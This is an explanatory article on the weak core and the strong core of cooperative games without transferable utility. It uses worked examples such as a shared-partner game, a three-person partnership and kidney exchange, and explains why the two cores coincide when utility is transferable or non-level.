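# The weak core and the strong core in cooperative games without transferable utility

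## What is a cooperative game without transferable utility?

Cooperative game theory studies players who can make binding agreements in groups. Its best-known solution concept is the core, the set of outcomes that no group of players can improve on by breaking away. If the members of a group can compensate one another in money, it makes no difference whether "improve" means that all of them gain or only that some gain and nobody loses. Without such compensation the two meanings can differ, so a cooperative game without transferable utility has two cores. The weak core consists of the outcomes for which no group has an alternative that all its members prefer. The strong core also excludes any outcome where some group could make at least one member better off and none worse off.

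### Players, coalitions and agreements

A game has a finite set $N$ of players, numbered from 1 to $n$. They may be people, firms, towns sharing a waterworks or parties in a parliament. A coalition is any nonempty set of players, including a single player or the set $N$ of all players, called the grand coalition. Three players can form seven different coalitions. A payoff vector is a list with one number for each player. For example, $(5, 5, 10)$ means that players 1 and 2 get 5 each and player 3 gets 10.

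In a non-cooperative model, the modeller specifies who can move when and what each player knows at that moment. Serrano (2007) explains in *Cooperative Games* that the predictions may be very sensitive to these details. A cooperative model leaves them out. The modeller assumes that a coalition can form and that certain payoffs are then available to its members, and asks which payoffs the players will end up with. Agreements inside a coalition are binding, so if two traders agree to split their profit 60 to 40, neither can take all of it.

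### One number for each coalition

In the simplest kind of cooperative game, called a game with transferable utility or TU game, each coalition $S$ has a single number $v(S)$, its worth, which the members can divide as they like. *Stable Allocations and the Practice of Market Design* (2012), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to that year's economics prize, gives a small example. A partnership of Mary, the senior partner, and two juniors, Peter and Paul, earns 135. Alone, Mary could earn 50 and each junior 10. Mary and one junior could earn 90, and the two juniors without her 25. These figures define the game completely. If Mary and Peter leave together, they can split their 90 however they like, for example 80 for her and 10 for him, or 45 each.

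What does it take for one number to be enough? Kaneko and Wooders, in *Utility Theories in Cooperative Games*, point out that the usual name covers two separate assumptions. One is a rule of the game: players may make side payments, which is to say that they may hand each other money. The other concerns preferences. Each player's utility must have the form

$$U_i(x,\xi)=u_i(x)+\xi,$$

where $x$ is the outcome (who gets which goods, which proposal passes) and $\xi$ is the money that player $i$ receives or, if it is negative, pays. An extra dollar then adds one unit to anybody's utility, whatever else happens. When player 1 hands player 2 five dollars, the utility of player 1 falls by 5 and that of player 2 rises by 5, and it looks as if utility had changed hands. Only the money has. Kaneko and Wooders are firm on this, because people often conclude that a TU game must involve comparing one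 person's happiness with another's, and it need not.

The formula does assume, though, that the amount a player would pay to have $x$ instead of $y$ doesn't depend on how rich they are. If a player is indifferent between outcome $x$ with one sum of money and outcome $y$ with another, they must remain indifferent when the same amount is added to both sums. Economists call this the absence of income effects. Kaneko and Wooders defend it as an approximation for players whose incomes are large relative to the payments in the game, so it is easier to accept when the players are trading a used bicycle than when they are trading a house.

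Even when every player values money in just this way, the rules may keep them from using it. Kaneko and Wooders give the case of three people who choose between two proposals, $x$ and $y$, by majority vote. Players 1 and 2 each get 10 from $x$ and nothing from $y$; player 3 gets nothing from $x$ and 15 from $y$. With side payments the three can pass $x$ and share its total of 20 however they please. They reach $(5,5,10)$, for instance, if players 1 and 2 each pay 5 to player 3. Forbid the payments and only two payoff vectors are left, $(10,10,0)$ and $(0,0,15)$. Nobody's preferences have changed. (The ban would be toothless if the vote were itself about how to divide a dollar, since the proposals would then do the work of the payments.)

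Many real allocation problems rule out side payments, or nearly do. The Royal Swedish Academy mentions the American market for new doctors, where hospitals fix wages before the matching of doctors to posts begins, and organ donation, where many people find payment repugnant. An everyday example is choosing a partner, for a dance or for life. Each person's payoff comes from the other's company, not from a share of a sum they earn together.

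### A set for each coalition

The shared-partner game is a three-player version of that problem. Player 2 can pair with player 1 or player 3, but not both, and players 1 and 3 cannot pair with each other. A paired player gets 1 and an unpaired player gets 0.

Players 1 and 2 can get 1 each by forming a coalition, but they cannot transfer payoff to each other. We therefore describe the coalition by the payoff vectors it can achieve, not by a total worth of 2. A worth of 2 would imply that player 1 could keep half a unit and give player 2 one and a half as a reward for not choosing player 3.

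That is how a game with non-transferable utility, or NTU game, works. For each coalition $S$ there is a set $V(S)$ of payoff vectors, with one number for each member of $S$, that the coalition can secure for its members. (The word "secure" takes it for granted, as Serrano notes, that the players outside $S$ cannot prevent it.) For the shared-partner game the sets are:

| Coalition $S$ | Payoff vectors in $V(S)$ |
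|---|---|
| any single player | at most 0 |
| players 1 and 3 | at most 0 each |
| players 1 and 2 | at most 1 each |
| players 2 and 3 | at most 1 each |
| all three | at most $(1,1,0)$, or at most $(0,1,1)$ |

The "at most" comes from the first of the usual assumptions about $V(S)$, that it is *comprehensive*, which means that if a vector is in the set, so is every vector that gives each member the same or less. The two players can actually reach only two points, $(0,0)$ by staying apart and $(1,1)$ by pairing up. With player 1's payoff on the horizontal axis and player 2's on the vertical axis, comprehensiveness expands these points into the quarter-plane below and to the left of $(1,1)$, including its edges. The set therefore contains $(1, 0.4)$, although no pairing gives anyone 0.4.

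Comprehensiveness is a harmless assumption. One reading is that a coalition may always settle for less; Kalai (2007), in *Games in Coalitional Form*, speaks of players freely disposing of utility. On another reading, $V(S)$ contains the payoffs that the coalition can be sure of reaching or exceeding. If two players can have 1 each, they can have at least 1 and 0.4, so $(1, 0.4)$ is also in $V(S)$. On both readings, every vector that comprehensiveness adds is no better for any member than one the coalition could already secure, so no coalition gains a new reason to break away.

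$V(S)$ must also be *closed*, which means that it contains its own boundary. In the sketch, the two edges of the quarter-plane and the corner where they meet belong to the set. If they did not, players 1 and 2 could get as close as they liked to $(1,1)$ without reaching it, so they could always improve slightly on any agreement and would never have a best one. Closedness prevents this problem, which would come from the mathematics rather than the players' interests. Most definitions add some bound on payoffs for a similar reason. Kaneko and Wooders, for example, require that the vectors in $V(S)$ that give every member at least what he could get alone form a bounded, nonempty set.

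The assumption of *superadditivity* ties the sets of different coalitions together. If two coalitions $S$ and $T$ have no member in common, then whatever they can secure separately they can also secure as one coalition:

$$V(S)\times V(T)\subseteq V(S\cup T).$$

The product on the left joins a payoff vector for $S$ to a payoff vector for $T$. In the sketch, players 1 and 2 can each secure 0 alone, which gives a quarter-plane with its corner at $(0,0)$. This lies inside the quarter-plane with its corner at $(1,1)$. With all three players, the pair of 1 and 2 can secure $(1,1)$ and player 3 alone can secure 0, so the grand coalition can secure $(1,1,0)$, as in the table. The argument for the assumption is that a merged coalition can always let its two parts act as they did before. The argument would fail if merging itself caused problems, as when a bigger committee takes longer to decide. Where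 the assumption holds, the grand coalition can do whatever the players could do split into smaller coalitions. Kalai uses this to set aside which coalitions will form and ask only which payoffs the grand coalition should settle on.

Some definitions also require $V(S)$ to be convex, meaning that it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its vectors. This makes sense if coalitions can toss coins. In the shared-partner game, a fair coin toss to decide which of the two rivals pairs with player 2 would give expected payoffs of $(\tfrac12, 1, \tfrac12)$. The game does not allow coin tosses, so that vector is not in $V(N)$, and $V(N)$ is not convex. Convexity is not essential to the idea of an NTU game. Bludov (2026), in *Linear Duality and Its Nonlinear Extension via Topological Covering Theorems*, defines these games without it, using sets that are nonempty, closed and comprehensive,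 together with a bound on payoffs and a zero point for players on their own.

### Where TU games fit in

A TU game is the special case in which $V(S)$ contains every payoff vector that sums to at most $v(S)$:

$$V(S)=\Big\{x:\ \sum_{i\in S}x_i\le v(S)\Big\}.$$

If players 1 and 2 in the sketch could divide a worth of 2, the quarter-plane would become the set of all points on or below the line $x_1+x_2=2$. The point $(1,1)$ would still be on the boundary, but it would no longer be special, because the line also passes through $(0.5,1.5)$ and $(2,0)$. Along that line, anything one player gives up goes to the other in full, whereas at the corner of the quarter-plane, a player who gives something up helps nobody.

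The line also runs through $(100,-98)$, so assuming TU means assuming that someone can pay the 98. Kalai therefore calls the TU description accurate only if the players have enough funds to make their transfers.

Sets of this form are automatically closed, because each contains its boundary, and comprehensive, because lowering anyone's payoff lowers the sum. Superadditivity becomes the condition $v(S)+v(T)\le v(S\cup T)$. If it holds, a vector for $S$ summing to at most $v(S)$ and a vector for $T$ summing to at most $v(T)$ together sum to at most $v(S\cup T)$. If it fails, the two coalitions can each divide their full worth, and the combined vector sums to more than $v(S\cup T)$. Mary's partnership satisfies the condition. For example, she and Peter can earn 90 and Paul can earn 10, for a total of 100, while the three together can earn 135.

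Many games have feasible sets that are neither quarter-planes nor half-planes. Suppose two traders swap goods without money, and $V(S)$ contains every payoff vector they can reach or exceed by redistributing what they own. One trader can usually raise the other's utility by giving up some goods, but the rate at which utility is exchanged varies from point to point, so the boundary of $V(S)$ is typically a curve. The name "non-transferable" is therefore a little misleading, as Kaneko and Wooders say of the older phrase "without side payments". Describing games by sets $V(S)$ covers cases where utility can be transferred freely, at a varying rate, or not at all.

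### From Gillies to Aumann and Peleg

The special case of transferable utility came first. When John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern founded the theory in 1944, they gave each coalition a number. Martin Shubik, who was a graduate student at Princeton soon afterwards, recalls in *Game Theory at Princeton, 1949-1955* (2017) that they did so to make the calculations manageable, not because logic required it. To economists, the assumption amounted to a magic "utility pill" that every trader valued at the same constant rate, and the prevailing view in the 1950s was that it made cooperative game theory virtually useless for economics.

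The core was developed within this TU theory. Donald Gillies studied its properties in his 1953 Princeton thesis, and Shubik believes that Lloyd Shapley named it. Accounts differ on who first treated it as a solution in its own right. Most credit Gillies, the Royal Swedish Academy credits both men, and Zhao (2018), in *Three little-known and yet still significant contributions of Lloyd Shapley*, argues that Shapley did so first, in 1955. The underlying idea dates back to 1881, when Francis Edgeworth described trades that no group of traders would want to undo, without assuming transferable utility. Shubik says he knew this when he put Edgeworth's problem into TU form, which he did because that form was much easier to work with.

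Shapley and Shubik pointed out in 1953 that a cooperative theory could manage with players who only rank outcomes, but a full development took longer. Aumann and Peleg announced the main results in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern solutions to cooperative games without side payments* (1960). Aumann gave the proofs in *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments* (1961), where he credited the basic ideas to himself and Peleg jointly. In the old theory, the number $v(S)$ served only to separate the payoff vectors that $S$ could achieve from those it could not. Aumann and Peleg dropped the number and started from the set of achievable vectors.

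With this set, Aumann could define domination. A payoff vector $x$ dominates another, $y$, if some coalition $S$ prefers $x$ to $y$ and can achieve its own members' part of $x$. The core is the set of undominated outcomes. The sets $V(S)$ specify what each coalition can achieve, but not which members must gain for the coalition to prefer $x$. Aumann required every member to gain, which is the most common definition. A rival definition requires only that some members gain and none lose.

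## When does a coalition block an outcome, and what are the two cores?

Suppose players 1 and 2 in the shared-partner game have agreed to pair, so that the payoffs are $(1,1,0)$. If players 2 and 3 paired instead, player 3's payoff would rise from 0 to 1 and player 2's would stay at 1. On Aumann's definition, players 2 and 3 have no objection to the agreement, because player 2 doesn't gain by switching. On the rival definition they do, because player 3 gains and player 2 doesn't lose.

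### Strong and weak blocking

Let $x$ be a feasible outcome, that is, a payoff vector in $V(N)$. A coalition $S$ *strongly blocks* $x$ if $V(S)$ contains a vector $y$ with

$$y_i>x_i\quad\text{for every member } i \text{ of } S.$$

It *weakly blocks* $x$ if $V(S)$ contains a vector $y$ with

$$y_i\ge x_i\ \text{ for every member } i \text{ of } S,\quad\text{and}\quad y_j>x_j\ \text{ for at least one member } j.$$

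The *weak core* is the set of feasible outcomes that no coalition strongly blocks. The *strong core* is the set of feasible outcomes that no coalition weakly blocks. Coalitions include single players and the grand coalition, so a three-player game has seven coalitions to check.

The two conditions differ only in how much the members must like $y$. Under both, the coalition must be able to secure $y$ by itself. Roth and Postlewaite (1977) draw the same distinction in *Weak Versus Strong Domination in a Market with Indivisible Goods*. Under either definition, a coalition in their market can make only changes it can carry out by trading its own members' goods.

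The payoffs of players outside $S$ don't affect whether $S$ blocks an outcome. When players 2 and 3 abandon $(1,1,0)$, player 1's payoff falls from 1 to 0, but this does not prevent 2 and 3 from blocking it. For a coalition of one player, the two conditions are the same, since no other member could be indifferent.

The two conditions differ on the edges of the quarter-plane for players 1 and 2, which has its corner at $(1,1)$. If the players have $(0.5,0.5)$, which is inside the set, both can gain, so they block strongly. If they have $(1,0.4)$, on the right-hand edge, player 2 can rise to 1 but player 1 cannot gain, so they block weakly but not strongly. At the corner, they cannot block in either sense.

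*On Scarf's theorem for Generalized Cooperative Games* (2025) states that a coalition $S$ can strictly improve on a payoff vector $x$ if its members' part of $x$ lies in the interior of $V(S)$. In that case, adding the same small amount to every member's payoff gives another vector in $V(S)$. The converse also holds. If some $y$ in $V(S)$ gives every member more than $x$ does, then all vectors close enough to the members' part of $x$ are still below $y$, so they are in $V(S)$ by comprehensiveness.

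If an outcome is in the weak core, each coalition $S$'s part of it lies outside $V(S)$ or on its boundary. The strong core also requires that $V(S)$ contain no other vector that gives every member of $S$ at least as much. On the quarter-plane's boundary, only the corner meets this condition.

### Why the strong core is the smaller one

The *weak* core is the set of outcomes that have no strong block, and the *strong* core is the set that have no weak block. Weak blocks are easier to find, because a strong block requires every member of the coalition to gain, so fewer outcomes survive them. The "strong" in "strong core" can be read as describing the outcomes in it, which withstand even weak blocks.

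Bonifacio, Juarez and colleagues (2022), in *Core and stability notions in many-to-one matching markets with indifferences*, take the pattern one step further. In their model of firms and workers, they also let a coalition object when nobody in it gains, provided that nobody loses and at least one member's match changes. This very weak kind of objection gives a "super core", which lies inside the strong core. (Such an objection need not show up in a payoff vector, as it may leave every number the same.)

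Terminology also varies between authors. Many write "dominates" where others write "blocks". Roth and Postlewaite refer to the core defined by strong domination and the core defined by weak domination, which is clumsy but hard to misread. Zhang (2025), in *The core of Shapley-Scarf markets with full preferences*, uses "weak core" and "strong core". Usage varies even within the literature on hedonic games, where players care only about who is in their own group. *Existence of Stability in Hedonic Coalition Formation Games* (2012) uses "strict core" for the smaller set, while *Individual and Group Stability in Neutral Restrictions of Hedonic Games* (2018) uses "strong core stable" for its members.

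| No coalition strongly blocks | No coalition weakly blocks | Used in |
|---|---|---|
| weak core | strong core | Zhang |
| core | strong core | Bonifacio and colleagues |
| core | strict core | *Existence of Stability in Hedonic Coalition Formation Games* |
| core stable | strong core stable | *Individual and Group Stability in Neutral Restrictions of Hedonic Games* |
| core defined by strong domination | core defined by weak domination | Roth and Postlewaite |

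The *strong $\epsilon$-core* is a different concept from the strong core. It belongs mainly to the theory of TU games, where it serves as a substitute when the core is empty. Suppose three towns save 120 by building one waterworks together, any two of them would save 90, and a town on its own saves nothing. If they share the 120 equally, any two towns have 80 between them and could have 90 by leaving. The core is empty because no division gives every pair at least 90. The three pairs would need 270 in total, but each town belongs to two pairs, so the pairs' shares add up to only 240.

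Now suppose that leaving has a cost. *Enabling inter-area reserve exchange through stable benefit allocation mechanisms* (2019) defines the strong $\epsilon$-core as the set of divisions of $v(N)$ in which every smaller coalition $S$ gets at least $v(S)-\epsilon$, a definition that goes back to Shapley and Shubik in 1966. With $\epsilon=10$, the equal division of the 120 qualifies. *Coalitional Games in MISO Interference Channels* (2014) explains how the weak $\epsilon$-core differs. The members of a departing coalition share one cost of $\epsilon$ in the strong version, but each of them bears a cost of $\epsilon$ in the weak version, so a cost of 5 per town is enough to keep the three together. Here "strong" and "weak" refer to the size of the cost of leaving, not to members who are indifferent. When $\epsilon$ is zero, both versions reduce to the ordinary core.

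### What a core outcome guarantees

The strong core lies inside the weak core. If every member of $S$ gains from $y$, then at least one member gains and none loses, so every strong block is also a weak block. Therefore, if no coalition weakly blocks an outcome, no coalition strongly blocks it either.

*Revealed Preference Analysis of Shapley–Scarf Housing Markets* (Salman, Lombardi and colleagues, 2025) uses data on which kind of social housing tenants in England held before and after a round of moves. The data don't record what the tenants wanted, so the paper tests whether any preferences would place the final allocation in the weak core, assuming that tenants of the same type want the same things. If no such preferences exist, none would place it in the strong core either, so failing the weak-core test is more informative than failing the strong-core test.

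The most that player $i$ can secure alone is $b_i$, the largest payoff in $V(\{i\})$. If an outcome gives player $i$ less than $b_i$, player $i$ alone strongly blocks it. Every weak core outcome therefore gives each player $i$ at least $b_i$, a property called *individual rationality*. Strong core outcomes have this property too, because they are also weak core outcomes.

Every outcome in the strong core is Pareto efficient, but an outcome in the weak core need not be. If $x$ is not Pareto efficient, some feasible $y$ makes at least one player better off and nobody worse off. Since $y$ is in $V(N)$, the grand coalition weakly blocks $x$ with $y$, so $x$ is not in the strong core.

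The same argument gives a weaker result for the weak core. If the grand coalition has no strong block, then no feasible outcome makes *everybody* better off, but there may still be one that helps some players and hurts none.

Aumann calls an outcome "group rational" when no alternative gives more to every player. Bhattacharya (2025), in *A look back at the core of games in characteristic function form*, calls such an outcome "Pareto-efficient", a term most economists reserve for the more demanding property. A theorem that every core outcome is Pareto efficient may therefore be weaker than it seems.

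Bhattacharya gives a two-player game in which the two cores differ. Alone, each player gets 0; together, each can get up to 2. The outcome $(1,2)$ is in the weak core because neither player can do better alone, and the two cannot both gain when player 2 already has the maximum. It is in the weak core even though $(2,2)$ is feasible and would give player 1 more without making player 2 worse off. The weak core consists of the vectors $(a,2)$ and $(2,a)$ with $a$ between 0 and 2. The strong core is the single point $(2,2)$.

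With two players, the only coalitions are the single players and the pair, so the conditions just proved necessary are also sufficient. An individually rational outcome is in the strong core if it is Pareto efficient, and in the weak core if no alternative makes both players better off. Aumann's 1961 paper includes a picture of such a game, in which the weak core is a broken line with a horizontal stretch at one end and a vertical stretch at the other. The sloping part between them, where one player can gain only if the other loses, is the strong core, which earlier writers called the "negotiation set".

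With three players, a coalition can block an outcome that is both individually rational and Pareto efficient. Suppose Mary, Peter and Paul's partnership earns 135 and pays Mary 50, Peter 30 and Paul 55. Nobody gets less than they could earn alone, and the outcome is Pareto efficient because the partners share the whole sum. But Mary and Peter receive 80 together and could earn 90 without Paul. If they split the 90 into 55 for Mary and 35 for Peter, both would gain, so the original outcome is outside even the weak core.

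Aumann also considered admitting as outcomes only payoff vectors that are individually rational, group rational, or both. An excluded vector cannot be in the core, but it also cannot be used to object to another vector, so restricting the outcomes might let more of the remaining ones into the core. He proved that the weak core is the same with or without these restrictions if the feasible payoffs form a polyhedron, a convex body with flat faces. If the surface is curved, the core can change. In his three-player counterexample, players 1 and 3 can object to $(0,1,0)$ with $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, but no group rational vector would work instead. The definitions given earlier avoid this problem because a coalition can object with any vector in $V(S)$.

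### The shared-partner game

Player 2 can pair with player 1 or player 3, and only paired players get 1. An outcome $x$ in the weak core has no negative payoffs, by individual rationality. Since $x$ is feasible, it is at most $(1,1,0)$ or at most $(0,1,1)$, so player 3 or player 1 gets exactly 0.

Suppose player 3 gets 0 and player 2 gets less than 1. Then players 2 and 3 can pair and have 1 each, which is more than either has now, so they strongly block $x$. If player 1 gets 0 and player 2 gets less than 1, players 1 and 2 strongly block $x$ by pairing. Player 2 must therefore get exactly 1, which leaves only the outcomes

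$$(a,1,0)\quad\text{and}\quad(0,1,b),\qquad 0\le a\le 1,\quad 0\le b\le 1.$$

No coalition strongly blocks any of these. Player 2 already has 1, and no coalition can secure more than that for any member, so no coalition that includes player 2 can strongly block. Coalitions without player 2 can secure at most 0 for each member, and players 1 and 3 already have at least 0. The weak core is therefore exactly this set. On a graph with player 1's payoff on one axis and player 3's on the other, it is an L-shape with its corner at the origin.

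The strong core lies inside the weak core, so these outcomes are the only candidates for it. At $(a,1,0)$, players 2 and 3 can pair. Player 3's payoff rises from 0 to 1 and player 2's stays at 1, so they weakly block the outcome, whatever $a$ is. At $(0,1,b)$, players 1 and 2 can pair. Player 1's payoff rises from 0 to 1 and player 2's stays at 1, so they weakly block the outcome, whatever $b$ is. The strong core is therefore empty.

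The table lists every block for six sample outcomes.

| Outcome | Coalitions that strongly block it | Coalitions that weakly block it |
|---|---|---|
| $(0,0,0)$ | $\{1,2\}$, $\{2,3\}$ | $\{1,2\}$, $\{2,3\}$, $N$ |
| $(1,0.6,0)$ | $\{2,3\}$ | $\{1,2\}$, $\{2,3\}$, $N$ |
| $(0,1,0)$ | none | $\{1,2\}$, $\{2,3\}$, $N$ |
| $(0.4,1,0)$ | none | $\{1,2\}$, $\{2,3\}$, $N$ |
| $(1,1,0)$ | none | $\{2,3\}$ |
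| $(0,1,1)$ | none | $\{1,2\}$ |

The last two rows show that Pareto efficiency is not enough. Both outcomes are efficient, but each leaves out a player who can offer player 2 an equally good pairing. If player 2 accepts every such offer, the players alternate between $(1,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1)$ forever.

*Stable allocations in discrete exchange economies* (2022) describes the indifferent member of a blocking coalition as someone whose permission the others need. Player 3 needs player 2's permission to pair, and a weak block requires only that player 2 not object, which leaves open why player 2 would agree. A pairing is worth 1 to player 2, and player 3 can't add anything to that. If player 3 could add even a small payment, the block would be strong.

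The excluded player need not end up with nothing. *Lattice Linear Predicate Algorithms for the Constrained Stable Marriage Problem with Ties* (2022) gives an example with two men and two women. Both women prefer the same man, and he is indifferent between them. Whichever woman he marries, the other prefers him to her own husband, so the two of them can weakly block the matching. Bonifacio and colleagues prove that in such markets the strong core consists of exactly the matchings that no individual or pair can weakly block, so it is empty here too, even though everyone has a spouse.

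The outcome $(0,1,0)$ is in the weak core even though players 1 and 2 could by themselves achieve $(1,1,0)$, which is better for player 1 and worse for nobody. They do not block $(0,1,0)$ because player 2 already has 1 and cannot gain. No pairing produces these payoffs, since player 2 gets 1 only by pairing with somebody, who then also gets 1. The vector is feasible only because comprehensiveness allows free disposal, as if player 1 had paired with player 2 and thrown the benefit away. Free disposal thus adds wasteful outcomes to the weak core. If we count only the payoffs that pairings produce, the weak core shrinks to $(1,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1)$, and the strong core is still empty.

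Weak core outcomes can be wasteful even without free disposal. In a house-trading example from Zhang, the outcome in which nobody trades is in the weak core, although a swap would help one owner and hurt no one. Adding a fourth player to the pairing game has a similar effect. If player 4 can pair only with player 3, the four players form a chain in which each can pair only with a neighbour. When players 2 and 3 pair, the payoffs are $(0,1,1,0)$. Players 2 and 3 cannot gain, and players 1 and 4 cannot pair with each other, so no coalition strongly blocks this outcome. But if players 1 and 2 paired and players 3 and 4 paired, all four would get 1.

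Csáji, Király and Mészáros-Karkus (2025) study pairing games of this kind in *The NTU Partitioned Matching Game for International Kidney Exchange Programs*. The players are countries or hospitals that want transplants for their own patients, and a pairing is a swap of donors between two patients who are incompatible with their own donors. When each player has just one patient, a set of swaps is in the weak core exactly when no two patients left without a transplant could swap with each other.

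For the strong core, any two patients who could swap donors must both receive a transplant. Otherwise a patient without one could swap with the other, who would lose nothing. In the chain of four players, the swaps between 1 and 2 and between 3 and 4 meet this condition. In the chain of three, no set of swaps can meet it, because each swap involves two patients and at least one is always left out. Csáji and colleagues also show that whenever either core is nonempty, it contains a set of swaps with the largest possible number of transplants. Organisers can therefore choose an outcome in the weak core without giving up any transplants, but they have to choose carefully, because other outcomes in the weak core may give fewer.

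## Why does the difference vanish when utility can be transferred?

In the shared-partner game, even a tiny payment from player 3 to player 2 would turn their weak block of $(1,1,0)$ into a strong one. Coalition members can always make such payments in a TU game, so the weak core and the strong core are the same.

### The core of a TU game

Write $x(S)$ for the total payoff of the members of $S$. Garcia-Segador, Grabisch and Miranda (2025), in *On the set of balanced games*, define the core of a TU game as the set of payoff vectors $x$ with

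$$x(N)=v(N)\quad\text{and}\quad x(S)\ge v(S)\ \text{ for every coalition } S.$$

The players divide exactly what the grand coalition is worth, and every coalition receives at least what it could earn by itself. (Some games have no such vector. The exact condition for one to exist, balancedness, is due to Bondareva and Shapley.)

Mary's partnership earns 135. She and either junior could earn 90, so the other junior can get at most 45. The two juniors could earn 25 without her, so she can get at most 110. Alone, Mary could earn 50 and each junior 10, so they must get at least that much. Shares of 55 for Mary and 40 for each junior meet all these conditions. Equal shares of 45 fail because Mary would do better alone.

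The inequalities don't mention blocking, but they describe the same outcomes as the two definitions that do. Suppose $S$ weakly blocks $x$ with a vector $y$. No member gets less under $y$ and at least one gets more, so the total rises:

$$x(S)<y(S)\le v(S).$$

Now start from the other end and suppose only that $x(S)<v(S)$. The coalition can divide the difference equally among its members:

$$y_i=x_i+\frac{v(S)-x(S)}{|S|}\quad\text{for every member } i \text{ of } S,$$

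where $|S|$ is the number of members. These payoffs sum to $v(S)$, so the coalition can secure them, and every member gains. The coalition therefore strongly blocks $x$.

A weak block thus implies $x(S)<v(S)$, which implies a strong block by the same coalition. Every strong block is also a weak block, so the three conditions are equivalent. The weak core and the strong core are therefore the same set, which consists of the feasible outcomes with $x(S)\ge v(S)$ for every $S$. For $S=N$ this gives $x(N)\ge v(N)$, and feasibility requires $x(N)\le v(N)$, so the payoffs sum to exactly $v(N)$.

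When the partnership paid Mary 50, Peter 30 and Paul 55, Mary and Peter could leave and have 10 more between them. If Mary took all 10, Peter would be indifferent about leaving. If she gave him 5 of it, both would gain. This is why Zhang calls the difference between the two kinds of blocking "inconsequential" in TU games.

The argument relies on the coalition's freedom to divide its worth as it likes. Ray, in *Lecture Notes on Binding Agreements*, notes that with some transferability it doesn't matter which kind of blocking defines the core, but warns that it may matter for refinements of the core. One of these is the egalitarian solution, in which every coalition must share its worth as equally as the threat of further blocking allows. Suppose two members of a larger group have payoffs of 1 and 0.5, and could earn 2 together and nothing alone. They would have to split the 2 equally, so the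 second player would gain 0.5 and the first would gain nothing. Because the second player can't share this gain, the pair blocks weakly but not strongly, even though utility is transferable.

### Undominated divisions

An older definition of the TU core compares complete divisions of $v(N)$. A division $y$ dominates a division $x$ if some coalition $S$ has $y(S)\le v(S)$ and every member of $S$ gets more under $y$ than under $x$. The core is the set of undominated divisions. This definition agrees with the inequalities as long as a division may give outsiders any amounts, including negative ones. If $x(S)<v(S)$, the members of $S$ can share $v(S)$ so that they all gain, and the outsiders get whatever remains of $v(N)$.

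Many authors consider only *imputations*, the divisions that give each player at least what they could earn alone. A coalition can then object only if enough remains to give each outsider what they could earn alone. Tijs and Rafels (1998), in *On the Cores of Cooperative Games*, call the set of undominated imputations the D-core and give conditions under which it equals the core.

*Non-Transferable Utility Coalitional Games via Mixed-Integer Linear Constraints* (Greco, Malizia and colleagues, 2014) gives a game in which the core and the D-core differ. Players 1 and 2 can each earn 1 alone, and player 3 can earn 2. Players 1 and 2 can earn 3 together, the other two pairs earn nothing, and all three together earn 4. The amounts the players can earn alone already add up to 4, so $(1,1,2)$ is the only imputation. It is in the D-core because no other imputation can dominate it. The core is empty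 because players 1 and 2 get 2 in total but could earn 3 together.

This cannot happen if

$$v(S)+\sum_{j\notin S}v(\{j\})\le v(N)\quad\text{for every coalition } S,$$

which superadditivity guarantees. Any coalition that could earn more than it gets can then take $v(S)$ and still leave each outsider their minimum, so the new division is an imputation. In the game of Greco and colleagues the condition fails, since 3 for the pair and 2 for player 3 make 5. The condition always holds when the core is nonempty, because a core division gives $S$ at least $v(S)$ and each outsider $j$ at least $v(\{j\})$. The core and the D-core can therefore differ only when the core is empty.

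### Non-levelness

The proof for TU games used a one-for-one rate of transfer, but it would also work at a much worse rate. It only requires that a member who gains can make everyone else in the coalition better off by giving up a little.

The set $V(S)$ is *non-level* if lowering any coordinate of a boundary point leads into the interior. Formally, Bhattacharya requires that if $x$ is on the boundary of $V(S)$ and $y\le x$ with $y\ne x$, then $y$ is in the interior of $V(S)$. The quarter-plane with its corner at $(1,1)$ fails, because lowering player 2's payoff from 1 to 0.4 gives $(1,0.4)$, which is still on the right-hand edge. The set of a TU coalition passes, because lowering anybody's payoff brings the sum below $v(S)$. A curved boundary also passes if it has no horizontal or vertical stretch.

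If $V(S)$ is non-level for every coalition $S$, the weak core and the strong core are equal. To prove this, suppose that $S$ weakly blocks an outcome $x$ with a vector $y$ in $V(S)$, and let $x_S$ be the members' payoffs in $x$. Then $x_S\le y$ and $x_S\ne y$.

- If $y$ is on the boundary of $V(S)$, then $x_S$ is in the interior, by non-levelness.
- If $y$ is in the interior, all points close to $y$ are in $V(S)$. Every point close to $x_S$ lies below one of them, so by comprehensiveness $x_S$ is in the interior too.

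In both cases the coalition can add the same small amount to each member's payoff and stay inside $V(S)$, so it strongly blocks $x$. Every coalition that weakly blocks an outcome therefore also strongly blocks it, so the two cores exclude the same outcomes.

*The Epsilon Core of a Large Replica Game* (Wooders, 1983) calls a version of this condition "quasi-transferable utility" and describes it as the absence of boundary segments parallel to the coordinate axes. *Epsilon Cores of Games with Limited Side Payments* (Kovalenkov and Wooders, 2001) states the condition informally: if one person can become better off while the others remain at least as well off, then everybody can become better off.

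Kovalenkov and Wooders also measure how much transfer a game allows. For a number $q$ between 0 and 1, they call a set $q$-comprehensive if, when any member gives up an amount $\phi$, any other member can receive $q\phi$. With $q=1$ this is transferable utility, and with $q=0$ it is ordinary comprehensiveness. If $q$ is positive, the set is non-level. However, a non-level set may not be $q$-comprehensive for any positive $q$, because the transfer rate may fall towards zero along the boundary.

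The same argument works in markets with divisible goods, even without money. Roth and Postlewaite consider traders with continuous and insatiable preferences. Suppose a reallocation makes some traders better off and leaves others indifferent. Those who gain can each give a little of a divisible good to those who are indifferent. By continuity, a small enough gift leaves the givers better off than before the reallocation, and by insatiability the recipients now gain as well. The givers must have some divisible good that the recipients want more of, such as flour, because a trader who has only a house cannot give away a small part of it.

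In some games, players can transfer payoff within small groups but not between them. Kovalenkov and Wooders give the example of marriage, where spouses can make concessions to each other but one couple doesn't compensate another. The grand coalition's set then fails to be non-level, because a gain to one couple need not help anybody else. The two cores are still equal if every coalition gets its payoffs by splitting into such groups and each group's own set is non-level. Suppose a coalition weakly blocks an outcome. Some member gains, and nobody in that member's group loses. The group therefore weakly blocks the outcome on its own, and since its set is non-level, it also strongly blocks it.

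### The case against assuming it

Bhattacharya objects that non-levelness implicitly assumes transferability. He compares two couples. The first couple share a household and an income. If an arrangement leaves one of them with $\epsilon$ less than they could have, without giving the other any more, they can divide the missing $\epsilon$ so that both gain, so non-levelness makes sense. The second couple are on a date, and each gets some enjoyment from what they do together. If one of them enjoys the evening less than they might have, the other, who is already enjoying it as much as possible, can't gain by putting this right, because people on a date don't normally pay each other for lost enjoyment.

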